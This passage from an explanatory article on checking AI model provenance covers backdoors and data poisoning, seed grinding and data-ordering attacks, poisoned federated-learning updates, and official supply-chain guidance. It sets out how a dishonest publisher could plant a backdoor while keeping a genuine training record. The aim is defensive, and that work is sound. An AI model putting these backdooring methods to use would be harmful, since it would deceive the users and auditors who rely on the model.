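| Exact repetition of the training | Same weights | The auditor, whoever read the program, and the authors of the corpus |
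| Zero-knowledge proof | Valid | Whoever read the program and checked the proof system, and the authors of the corpus |

The model passes every time because the poisoned documents are part of the data that the publisher used. A dishonest publisher could exploit this by posting the documents on the web under another name, collecting them with the rest of the training data and then following the proper training procedure. The entire record would be genuine, and the publisher could plausibly blame a stranger for the poisoning.

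Releasing the training data would at least let other people look for poisoned examples. A few projects already do this. EleutherAI released its Pythia models with their training data, 154 checkpoints per model, and tools for reconstructing the exact order of the training examples. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and checkpoints for its OLMo models.

Reading documents at random would not help much. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the corpus would contain about 155 million, and someone who read 10,000 of them would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A program could do better by searching for phrases that occur a few hundred times and are always followed by something strange, such as the gibberish in the experiment. A few hundred product reviews that favour one brand, or code examples with the same subtle flaw, would be harder to find because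 they look much more like ordinary text.

Open training data are more useful once someone has noticed odd behaviour. An investigator who suspects a particular trigger can find every document that contains it, see what the model learned to associate with it, and perhaps trace who posted those documents. A developer could then remove them and retrain the model.

But the user also needs evidence that the publisher trained the model on the released data, since a dishonest publisher could release a copy with the poisoned examples removed. An attestation or an exact repetition of the training can provide that evidence.

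### Who chooses the random numbers

A publisher that picks the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor even if the data and code are clean. Goldwasser and colleagues built a backdoor this way, and *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) showed that the order of clean examples can be enough to plant one. If the publisher includes its chosen numbers in the training record, an auditor who reruns the training with them will reproduce the backdoor.

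One precaution is to require that all random numbers come from a standard generator, which expands a short seed into as many numbers as the training needs. The publisher then cannot put numbers of its own choosing into the record, because they would not match the generator's output. But the publisher can still try many seeds and keep the one that suits it. If one seed in 1,000 gave a small model a weakness the publisher could use, a publisher who could train the model a few thousand times would probably find such a seed.

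Choi and colleagues therefore proposed a way for the publisher to commit to a seed before training. One way to take the choice away completely would be this:

1. The publisher posts the hashes of its data and code in a public log.
2. A source that the publisher cannot control, such as a public lottery draw held afterwards, supplies the seed.
3. The publisher trains with that seed, and a verifier checks the training against the log.

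The publisher must fix the data before the seed is drawn. Otherwise, it could look for a version of the data that works badly with that seed. The log must also show every attempt, or the publisher could register 1,000 runs and report only the one it preferred.

### What an attested server can prove in federated learning

In federated learning, the server's work is the easiest part to verify. An attested server can prove that it clipped every update to the agreed size, weighted the updates as promised and added the right amount of noise. Google's newer system runs the training on the server, and the attestation covers that training too. Participants must then trust the chip maker and whoever audits the listed programs, but they depend much less on the operator's honesty.

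The attestation does not cover what participants send, so the server could prove that it had combined the updates as promised even if a phone had sent a poisoned one.

Participants could in principle prove their own part of the training too. Jia and colleagues suggested that machines training a model together could each submit a proof-of-learning with their update. But the server would need the participant's examples to repeat the training steps and check the proof, and federated learning is supposed to keep those examples private. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that, but a phone would probably need more than 15 minutes to prove each training step for the biggest Gboard models in the newer system. The researchers' computer took that long for a classifier of about the same size.

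If phones became fast enough to prove that each update came from the agreed training program, those proofs would rule out model replacement, because the program does not multiply updates by 100. They would not stop a participant from running the program on falsely labeled data. Wang and colleagues planted edge-case backdoors with data poisoning alone, so each of their malicious participants could have supplied a valid proof.

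Members of a small federation have more options. Ten hospitals could agree to let an outside auditor inspect each hospital's data on site and record a hash of the data, and then require each hospital to prove that it trained on the data with that hash. They would have to trust the auditor to recognise a poisoned scan.

### What official guidance asks of organisations

The most detailed official advice on using other people's models comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), together with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency. They published it in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Among other things, they advise organisations to:

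- get models from reputable providers, and treat everything from the web as untrusted
- require a bill of materials, and prefer models whose documentation names the data sources and known limitations
- use file formats that cannot run code
- check hashes and signatures, and keep a register of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved
- test models at the start and regularly afterwards, and monitor their inputs and outputs
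- write security requirements into contracts, and make sure suppliers report incidents

Most of this would help against malware, impersonation and files altered in transit. The agencies acknowledge that hashes and signatures only confirm that something matches its source, and do not cover anything that happened before publication. They say fuller tracking of a dataset's history is still in development.

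The recommended testing would catch few backdoors, because ordinary tests rarely include the trigger. The agencies also recommend reproducible builds, in which the developer releases the components and instructions so that users can build the model themselves and compare hashes. For a large language model, users would have to repeat the whole training run, which few could afford even if the publisher released the data.

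They also suggest running several models on the same problem and comparing the answers, which could expose a backdoor when it activates. If one of three models approves a loan that the others refuse, a person can review the decision. This works only if the models do not share the backdoor, so they should not be built on the same base model or trained on the same poisoned text. An organisation would often struggle to establish that. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that only 29.6% of models on Hugging Face name a base model. Some of the others have no base model, but the hub's records do not show which.
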